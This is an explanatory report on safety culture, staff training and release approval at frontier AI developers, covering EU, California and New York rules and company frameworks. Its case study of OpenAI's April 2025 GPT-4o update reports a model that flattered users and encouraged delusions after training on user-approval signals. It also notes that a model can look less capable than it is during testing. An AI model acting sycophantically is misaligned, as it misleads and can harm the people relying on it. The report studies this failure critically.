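# Safety culture and staff training in AI development organisations

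## What are safety culture and staff competence?

Safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when safety conflicts with other goals, such as speed or profit. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a task to a set standard, which people build through training, knowledge and experience. Engineers and regulators developed both ideas in industries where one mistake can kill many people, such as nuclear power, oil and rail. Researchers now apply them to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but nearly all the evidence still comes from the older industries, and little comes directly from inside AI companies.

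### A term from Chernobyl

The phrase "safety culture" entered nuclear safety in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident by a group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The group wrote more about it in 1988 but left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) then defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that "as an overriding priority" safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the agency had widened the wording from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, uses this wider version.

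The 1991 report divides safety culture into two parts. The first is the framework that managers provide, which covers responsibilities, staffing levels, training and what bonuses reward. The second is how individuals respond to that framework. According to the report, a good operator stops before a task to ask what could go wrong and whether he or she knows enough to proceed. The experts expected every reader to reply "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

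The definition is difficult to apply because people must judge how significant an issue is before they can give it the attention it deserves. In *Taming Prometheus*, a review of the literature, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) quotes Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants and called this judgement "the crux of the quandary". Staff at an AI developer face the same problem with less evidence, since a newly trained model doesn't have decades of operating records.

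### Climate and compliance

Safety climate is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how seriously their organisation takes safety at that moment. The National Academies' *Safety Culture*, a chapter from a 2016 study of offshore oil and gas, calls it a snapshot. Workers form their view by watching what managers do when production and safety conflict. If a supervisor lets staff skip a check whenever a deadline is near, workers conclude that safety is a low priority, regardless of the official policy. The chapter also reports a consistent finding that senior executives rate their organisation's safety culture more highly than middle managers and front-line staff do. A survey that pools everyone's answers can hide this difference.

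Surveys are cheap, and much of the research meant to measure culture measures climate instead, as Silbey complains. This affects how much readers can trust the main findings. The National Academies committee cites several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) that link a stronger safety culture to more rule-following and fewer accidents. To the extent that the earlier studies used surveys, they link accidents to what staff say about safety. An accident-free year could itself make staff speak well of their employer.

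Written compliance is different from both safety culture and competence. A company complies when its staff do what the rules require and can produce the paperwork. The IAEA experts held that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically". The offshore committee went further, saying that rules can lull people into feeling invulnerable and that nobody respects or enforces some rulebooks. Neither group wanted fewer rules for their own sake, and the IAEA's list of good habits includes following procedures and refusing shortcuts.

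*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI developers' safety frameworks, which are written policies stating which risks a developer tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a set level of danger. It gave one company's framework 75% for "strong risk culture" because the document mentions building "risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, with ongoing training to support it. That is a reasonable way to grade a document, but the sentence is evidence of what the company intends and doesn't show what those engineers do just before a launch.

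### Training, skill, authority and time

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines competence as the ability to perform activities "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". HSE's *Why is competence important?* adds that training is "not sufficient on its own", because people consolidate a skill by practising it, and that staff need refresher training for tasks that are rare, complex or critical to safety. The guidance applies to managers too. HSE holds that poor management of competence contributed to the disasters at the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia and at BP's Texas City refinery. In HSE's *What is competence?*, Judith Hackitt, as the regulator's chair, asks "every director, manager and worker" to be able to recognise and control risks. *Rail staff competence*, from the British rail regulator ORR, gives a nearly identical definition. People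 get least practice in abnormal operations and emergencies, which is when ORR warns that competence matters most.

Companies often fail to distinguish between attending the training, having the skill, having the authority to act on what one finds, and having the time to do so. Staff can have some of these without the others, and attendance is the easiest to count.

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI developer tests how well a new model can break into computer networks, and it scores low. Reading the logs, she sees that in eleven of sixty attempts the model stopped early because it could not find a tool that was available. She has taken the company's course on this kind of testing, knows how to track down the fault, and has two free days. She repairs the test and runs it again, and the score doubles. But only the head of testing can reopen a result once he has signed it off. He tells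 her to log the new score for the next version, and the company releases the model on the basis of the old one.

She lacked authority, which another course would not have given her. If she had lacked the skill, she might have mistaken the missing tool for a harmless glitch. If she had had less time, she would never have opened the logs. The company's training records would look the same in all three cases.

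The IAEA report treats these things separately. It calls for training programmes that test technical competence, documented lines of authority with no gaps or overlaps, and enough experienced staff for people to work "without undue haste or pressure". People who have authority on paper may still have little influence in practice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of industrial disasters to AI and cites experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect once colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. A critic with no independence, no access to the relevant information and no influence over the decision can make a process look rigorous without changing anything.

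Production pressure is pressure to save money or time, or to ship more, that competes with safety work, usually by taking time away from it. According to the National Academies committee, production pressure has an advantage because production problems feel acute and safety problems feel chronic, so people deal with production today and put off safety. Kroll and colleagues recount an example from Chernobyl, where the plant delayed a planned safety test for many hours, into the night, so that it could keep supplying power to factories with quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how hazardous the reactor's condition had become. The IAEA experts' partial remedy was to stop tying rewards to output alone.

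### The people on whom an AI release depends

Besides the analogy with reactors, a proposal for regulating AI also supports treating staff as part of an AI system's safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below a set limit. Their evidence would include test results as well as information about the organisation's information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency. The proposal leaves open how well any developer could demonstrate this.

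Job titles vary between companies, but the work that matters most for safety falls into five kinds.

| Job | Main work | Typical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who train models | Choose the data, run the training, shape the model's behaviour | Is this odd reading a bug, or a reason to stop? |
| Dangerous-ability testers | Try to get the model to help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Have we tried hard enough for a low score to mean anything? |
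| On-call incident responders | Take alerts at any hour and contain the damage | Should I shut this off before I understand it? |
| Security staff | Protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and the computers around it | How much access do staff, contractors and the model itself need? |
| Release approvers | Give or refuse consent before the company releases a model or uses it internally | Is the evidence good enough, and is the remaining risk acceptable? |

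Before training a model, researchers decide what data to use and what to leave out, such as detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses. Training then typically occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Software does nearly all of the work, but people watch the measurements, and when one jumps, somebody must decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier saved copy or stop. Idle chips cost a great deal of money, so production pressure can affect such decisions months before anyone has set a launch date.

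Further training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The refusals reflect what staff wrote in the guidelines and how they settled the borderline cases.

Testers examine the model next, though many companies also have them examine earlier copies. A tester who gives the model better tools and more attempts will usually get a higher score, so deciding when to stop is a safety decision, and no rulebook can fully settle it in advance. The testers then write a summary of their findings. Approvers may see only that summary, and each round of shortening tends to remove doubts.

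By this time the company's engineers may be using the model to write code, in which case someone has approved it for internal use on less evidence than the public release will need. Security staff have to decide which parts of the company's network the model can access while testers are still finding out what it can do.

The release approvers compare the results with the safety framework. Their decision is easy when every score is far below the danger level. It is harder when scores are near that level, tests disagree, or safeguards are too new to have a record. After release, the people on call make the difficult decisions. One of them may see an unusual pattern of use at three in the morning and have to decide whether it is an attack and whether to wake somebody.

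Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" to include these human parts, even review procedures and staff incentives. The symptoms of trouble they list for AI include safety reviews without veto power and goals that reward releases. They argue from past disasters and selected examples, and do not count how many AI developers have either problem.

### Silbey's objection and the reply

Silbey argues that nobody can set a company's culture from above and count on the result, because culture consists of meanings and practices that people continually remake as they work, often in conflict with one another. In her account, engineers and managers see culture as an instrument that the right programme can put in place, with predictable effects. Kroll and colleagues compare this view to installing an operating system.

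Silbey's sharper criticism is that the safety-culture literature contains almost nothing on conflicting interests or inequality, and she thinks this omission shifts blame onto people with less power. BP named worker fatigue as one of the root causes of the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. An independent panel traced the fatigue to managers who met production needs with routine overtime when they could have hired more people. Staff at the bottom also tend to have the information that matters but lack the standing to make superiors believe it, which was also the invented engineer's problem. Silbey puts more faith in outside groups with their own interests, such as regulators, courts, unions and insurers.

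She also claims that talk of safety culture spread as governments dismantled those outside checks. Her evidence is mostly the timing. More than 2,250 articles used the phrase between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. That evidence seems weak, and she herself claims only an affinity between the two trends, not that one caused the other. Her argument about blame does not depend on this historical claim.

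The best-known reply, by another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, concedes a good deal. In *Why 'safety cultures' don't work*, he dismisses campaigns for hearts and minds as wishful thinking at best and, at worst, a disguised way of blaming workers. But he argues that if culture means "the way we do things around here", leaders can change what people do, and attitudes will follow. For example, drivers who wore seatbelts once looked fussy, but after the law imposed fines, people grumbled and complied, and most now think wearing one is sensible. On drilling rigs, a missing finger was a badge of honour until managers had insisted on different behaviour for long enough. Hopkins therefore wants companies to monitor whether staff follow procedure, revise bonuses, and have safety experts report to the top of the company. At BP before the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, those experts answered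 to commercial managers.

The finger and seatbelt examples concern common injuries, though, and Hopkins admits that four years after Macondo he could find very little sign of a similar shift for major accidents. People learn from experience, and almost nobody has experienced a catastrophe. The most serious AI risks are also of this rarer kind.

A better example for the reply is SUBSAFE, the programme the US Navy set up after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. The National Academies' *Implementing Change in Offshore Safety Culture* describes how a design goes forward only if three separate authorities agree: the manager of the submarine programme, a technical authority, and an authority for quality and safety. The Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat accidents in the roughly 50 years before the programme. The National Academies report counts no losses among submarines in the programme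 over the next 50 years, while Kroll and colleagues count one, the *Scorpion*. The two sources evidently disagree about whether she belonged to the programme, but she had gone back to sea after the Navy cut safety-critical work from her overhaul. Other things about submarines changed over that century, so SUBSAFE can't account for all of the improvement, but unlike Hopkins's examples, its record covers rare disasters.

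Changing a safety culture is slow and often fails. The National Academies committee reports that fewer than half of change programmes, across many industries, meet their goals. Some oil companies made time in a safety post a step towards senior management, but this bred cynicism where people treated it as a formality. The committee quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who thought that cultures change in "bits and pieces", and only when the change also fixes a problem people can see in their work.

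Hopkins and Silbey would both examine reporting lines and workloads before putting up safety posters. They disagree about who will make a company do this. Hopkins also wants stronger regulators, but much of his advice assumes a chief executive who is "really concerned", and Silbey's doubts apply to chief executives who are not. Kroll and colleagues consider a single decision, in which a junior employee overrules a senior one on safety grounds. A culture may permit this, but the override will hold only if the organisation has already decided to accept the short-term loss.

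## What training do laws, standards and company policies require?

Very few rules require an AI developer to show that its staff can do their jobs, though more require it to offer some training or to write down who is responsible for what. As of December 2026, the most demanding text is a voluntary EU code, which lists qualifications for people who test advanced models but none for those who approve a release. US state laws leave staff competence almost entirely to the developer.

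### The AI literacy duty in Europe

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has placed a duty about staff knowledge on companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. Originally, companies had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else operating AI on their behalf. Those people include contractors, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Human Resources In The EU*, such as a call centre that runs a client's AI tool for sorting calls.

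In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty through the Digital Omnibus, a law that amends several parts of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort but not to achieve a result. The new wording was a compromise, and the duty still goes further than a purely voluntary scheme.

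The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every type of company and created extra work, particularly for smaller ones. That reasoning is fair for a small firm that has bought a chatbot, but the softer wording also applies to the largest AI developers, which could easily afford to test what their staff know.

National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. Their powers to act on a breach are less clear. *Whose job is AI literacy?*, a guide from the consultancy Digital Workplace Group, advises that there is no separate fine, though poor training could increase the penalty if something else goes wrong. In its guidance on the old wording, the Commission's AI Office declined to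 require any particular course or certificate, but warned that giving staff the instructions for use might not be enough.

Article 4 also has little to do with building a model. It covers people who deal with the "operation and use" of AI systems, and a separate clause exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The duty therefore seems not to apply to a researcher's work training a new model, although it does apply to a colleague in sales who uses last year's model to draft emails.

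Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement does not apply to the organisations that develop the systems. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) is for companies whose models are capable enough to pose risks to society as a whole. The experts who chaired the drafting expected it to cover between five and fifteen companies. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in Article 55 of the AI Act are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show by other means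 that it meets them.

Signatories must divide responsibility for serious risks among four jobs. The chapter describes one arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives such as the head of research or the head of product own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development.
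- An internal auditor or similar person assures the board that the whole process is adequate.

The rule about the risk officer addresses a fault that Hopkins found at BP, where safety experts reported to commercial managers. But the chapter does not specify what any of these four must know. The heads of research and product need only be "suitable", and a company could comply even if nobody on its board committee could understand a test report.

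The company's board or senior managers must also ensure that people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. Evidence of this could include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, and anonymous surveys showing that staff understand it and feel comfortable raising concerns, but a company may offer other evidence. Such surveys measure safety climate and have the weaknesses already described.

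The chapter is far more exact about the people who test models for dangerous abilities. Its Appendix 3.4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires each testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. A team that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore needs to know some biology. The appendix gives three examples of a suitable qualification:

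- a PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a testing method that other experts have reviewed or that is in wide use
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience where the field is new

Testers must also have time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. Testers need engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The hypothetical engineer in the previous section found such a bug. Under the code, she would have had the time and support to fix it, but she still couldn't have reopened the result on her own authority. Her company would have to update its report to the AI Office if it had good reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer held.

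These qualifications are credentials, a looser standard than competence as Britain's HSE uses the term. Someone with a doctorate in virology may never have tested an AI model, and the chapter does not require refresher training or a supervised trial run. But no licensing exam exists for this work, and a stricter list could exclude good testers who learned on the job. The EU could tighten the list later, since the chairs recommended reviewing the chapter at regular intervals that companies could predict, such as every two years.

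Outside testers must meet similar requirements. A signatory must appoint independent evaluators with significant expertise in the risk, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe or an early search has found nobody suitable. In its report to the AI Office, the company must justify its choice of outside evaluator against the qualification criteria, but for its own testers it has to describe only the access and resources they received. The AI Office may therefore learn more about the qualifications of outside evaluators than about those of the company's own testers.

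The chapter comes closest to prescribing a course in its requirements on security. Signatories must make staff aware of insider threats. The listed method is training on how to recognise and report them, but a company may use another that achieves the same purpose. Staff who could gain access to unreleased model weights must pass background checks, and the company must periodically test the integrity of its personnel.

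The chapter sets deadlines for incident responders but doesn't specify the training or practice they need to recognise an incident and report it in time. A signatory has five days after becoming aware of its model's role to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists their safety topics as model safety,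 security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The list does not include staff qualifications, although questions about security could well touch on them.

Regulators need competent staff too. In July 2025, the chairs of the chapter praised the AI Office's experts but thought there were far too few of them, and backed a call to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also said staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, which left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. The National Academies committee saw much the same pattern in the oil industry, with urgent work pushing out important work.

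### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure that the company carries out the rest, and reviewing risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

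SB 53 requires no training in how to assess or control serious risks. It sets no qualifications for testers and no knowledge requirements for the people who approve releases. A company could meet the governance requirement by describing its committees and reporting lines. The law does require developers to tell staff who work on these risks about their whistleblower rights, but this information does not improve their skill at the work.

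A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can seek in court. The state could therefore sue a company that voluntarily commits in its framework to retraining its incident responders every six months and then stops doing so. It would have no training commitment to enforce if the framework never mentioned training. A cautious company lawyer would presumably advise keeping such promises vague, so the penalty may discourage the specific commitments that would be most useful.

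New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was originally stricter. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel. An amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 replaced this requirement with a duty to publish a framework covering internal governance, among other things. Naming a responsible person gives a regulator somebody to question, though it doesn't make that person competent.

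Under the original version, a first violation could have cost a developer up to $10 million and a later one up to $30 million. The amendment cut both maximums by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and bad publicity would probably hurt it more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law gives a new state office the power to make rules, so New York may still add detail.

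### Two voluntary standards

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, has the clearest general rule on competence. Under clause 7.2, an organisation must decide what competence is needed by people whose work affects how well its AI performs, and make sure they have it through education, training or experience. Where they fall short, it must act, check whether the action worked, and keep documents as evidence. Clause 7.3 adds that people must be aware of the organisation's AI policy, their own part in it, and the consequences of not conforming.

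The requirement to check whether training worked goes beyond Article 4, but each organisation decides what skills its staff need. An auditor can establish that a company defined the skills its testers need and kept records showing that they have them, but the company's definition may be undemanding. Certification is voluntary, though a company that wants a certificate must satisfy an outside auditor and correct any failings, or risk losing the certificate.

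The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organisations give staff and partners training in AI risk management that fits their duties. It also recommends that they define, assess and document the proficiency of people who operate AI systems or work with them. No one inspects whether companies follow this advice, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

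Both documents now have a small role in law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer could respond by adopting ISO's competence clause, which it would then have to follow, or by writing a paragraph of general statements.

### What the companies promise

Developers' published frameworks contain little about staff. In December 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It identified nine common elements, such as danger thresholds, protection for model weights and conditions for halting a release. All twelve policies include some form of accountability, meaning oversight from inside or outside the company. Staff training, drills and qualifications are not among the nine elements.

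Companies still need skilled staff to keep some of the promises. Seven of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they will test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. An inexperienced tester can easily fail to do this without realising it.

Of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic had the clearest commitment to emergency exercises. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, commits the company to write procedures for emergencies, such as a security incident involving model weights or the need to pause training, and to run exercises that check its readiness. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year, but a commitment that old is poor evidence of current practice. Under version 2 of the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves OpenAI's accounts of how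 its models might cause severe harm. Google DeepMind built version 3.0 of its framework around levels of dangerous capability. None of the three companies requires testers or people who approve releases to pass an exam or hold a licence.

A company may have stricter rules in unpublished internal manuals. At least one company also promises ongoing training in "risk-aware practices" in its published framework, and that phrase earned it credit in the grading exercise described earlier. But it would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken such a general promise. Developers can also change their promises, since all twelve policies provide for updates. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

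### A three-hour course in AI ethics

None of these instruments contains a syllabus. In October 2026, Prégent and Grinbaum, two researchers at CEA-Saclay, a French public research centre, tried to supply some of the missing content in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*. The paper starts from a survey in which practitioners had particular difficulty turning ethical requirements into design decisions. For example, an engineer may accept that human oversight matters without knowing who should do it or at what stage.

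The skill consists of four tasks. Participants first use a checklist to find the ethical problems in a project. They then match each problem to one of seven standard requirements, such as privacy or technical robustness, and choose practical measures from a prepared collection. Finally, they identify conflicts between measures. For instance, detailed logs improve accountability but may expose private information.

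Each three-hour session has 30 minutes of theory, 90 minutes of practice in groups of up to seven, and a discussion in which the groups defend their choices. One version is for people who design AI systems and another is for people who review them. The exercises draw on real European projects, and the researchers revised the material after pilot sessions. In early pilots, participants had trouble with the matching step, although it looks like the easy one.

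This course is more concrete than anything in Article 4, and a company could reasonably count it as support for AI literacy. Prégent and Grinbaum deliberately avoid fixed correct answers because the right measure depends on the system and the people it affects. That is sensible teaching, but it makes it hard to set a pass mark for competence. The course covers AI ethics in general, so it would not teach someone to test a model for cyberattack skills or to shut one down in an emergency.

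### Duties to train and duties to show competence

A company can meet a training duty by putting on a course, whereas a competence duty requires evidence that people can do the work.

| Instrument | Duty to provide training | Duty to show competence | Who checks, and what failure brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Support for AI literacy, in any form | None | National authorities; apparently no separate fine |
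| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Insider threats, or an equivalent measure | Model testers only, mainly through credentials | AI Office; fines for breaching the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the company's framework promises | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Left to the company's framework | Left to the company's framework | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
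| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Where staff lack the competence they need | Yes, to a standard the organisation sets | Outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate; possible loss of it |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended | Nobody; no penalty |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Varies; Anthropic's version 2.2 promised exercises | No exam or licence at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind | The company itself, and California for large developers |

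## Who approves an AI release, and what must they know?

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision to release a model. At Anthropic the chief executive shares that decision with one designated officer, and Google DeepMind leaves it to a governance body that it doesn't name. None of the three publishes the qualifications that the people who decide must have. By contrast, a European drug company can't sell a batch of tablets until a person with prescribed education and experience has certified it, and nobody may run an American power reactor without passing a licensing examination.

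### The approval chains at three developers

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The board |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, who draft the risk assessment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one special case |
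| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate" governance body | Not named |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's approval process in an appendix. Before a launch, staff report on what the model can do and, if it has reached a level the framework treats as dangerous, on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive may reject the group's advice or decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

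The group also depends on the people it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms. OpenAI wants the terms to bring in fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but a member who often raises objections may need reappointment from the person who received them.

The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. When OpenAI made that committee independent, it named as chair Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the head of the website Quora, a retired general and a former Sony lawyer. So at least one member could read a test report without help, but neither document requires that of a successor. Company leadership also briefs the committee, so its members may see only the evidence the decision-makers found persuasive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance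 Framework*, a later document written to satisfy California and EU law, refers readers to the same appendix.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specialists write a risk report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. The officer also approves relevant release decisions between reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally receive the report after those two approve it. Their consent is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that competitors' models already pose much of the danger.

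The policy's governance section doesn't specify who prevails if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who may dismiss the officer. It promises protection from retaliation to staff who report breaches of the policy, and requires complaints about the officer to reach at least one director.

Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers of its risk reports to have significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities, know how such tests can mislead, and have no financial interest in the company. It sets no such standard for the officer who makes the decision. In April 2026, the trust gained the power to approve the choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's online version history (2026).

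In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a model with dangerous abilities would go on general release only if a governance body approved its safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. This amounts to a veto, but the company did not say who would hold it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to an "appropriate governance function". A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, complains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the governance section does not say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The company may have clear internal rules, but outsiders can't assess what the approvers know without knowing who they are.

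### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its current approval chain on 15 April 2025. Nine days later it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within a week because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. A sycophantic model can praise a bad business plan or encourage a delusion.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group apparently had no formal role in approving the update. As an ordinary personality update, it went through the company's general launch process, which had looser rules for this kind of problem. The group's framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. The April revision had also removed persuasion from the framework's list of tracked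 dangers.

The fault arose in training. OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score well on a mix of signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own. Together they seem to have weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

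Engineers made many candidate versions and tried the best few on a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. HH had also done well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. No pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

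OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers found the model slightly off but their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The newspaper relied largely on anonymous staff and the company was explaining its own mistake, so neither account settles how clear the warning was, but in both the approvers had a warning and launched the model anyway.

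They did so because of what OpenAI calls "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". Those signals deserved less weight than they got. The new training signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial partly measured the same thing, so a model that had only learned to flatter would pass.

In an invented example, an approver starts with a 10% suspicion (odds of 1 to 9) that the new version is too flattering. Users would prefer it 90% of the time if it is too flattering and 60% of the time if it is sound, so a good trial result multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the suspicion to about 14%. The users' approval is therefore a weak reason to worry more. Expert testers would say the model feels off in half of the flattering cases and a tenth of the sound ones, so their complaint multiplies the odds by five and raises the suspicion from 14% to about 45%. Nobody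 at OpenAI had such numbers, and the calculation treats the two signals as independent. But as long as flattery makes users more likely to approve, their approval can't count as evidence against flattery.

The decision was harder to make in April than it looks now. The AI newsletter Interconnects says that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. It adds that models often seem odd and that testers can talk themselves into or out of a worry. An approver who stopped every update that felt slightly off might release very few.

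OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the complaints were clear enough that it changed the model's standing instructions overnight. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Restoring the old version was also a release decision, and a doubtful one. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases span months and several versions, so they can't be attributed to HH, which was live for only a few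 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, shortly after a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI changed what evidence its approvers get and how they are supposed to weigh it. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, and to block on testers' judgement even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes suit the failure well, but the new rule depends on an approver who will refuse a popular model because a few colleagues dislike it. In its announcement, OpenAI did not give testers a veto, or say who approves a model's behaviour and what that person must know.

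### Medicines and reactors

The EU's medicines directive, 2001/83/EC, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently at its disposal, who certifies in a register that each batch complies with the law and with the product's marketing authorisation. The person normally needs a degree course of at least four years in pharmacy, chemistry, biology or a related field. The directive lists a dozen subjects the course must cover, from organic chemistry to toxicology. It also requires two years' practical experience at a licensed drug manufacturer, or less after a longer degree.

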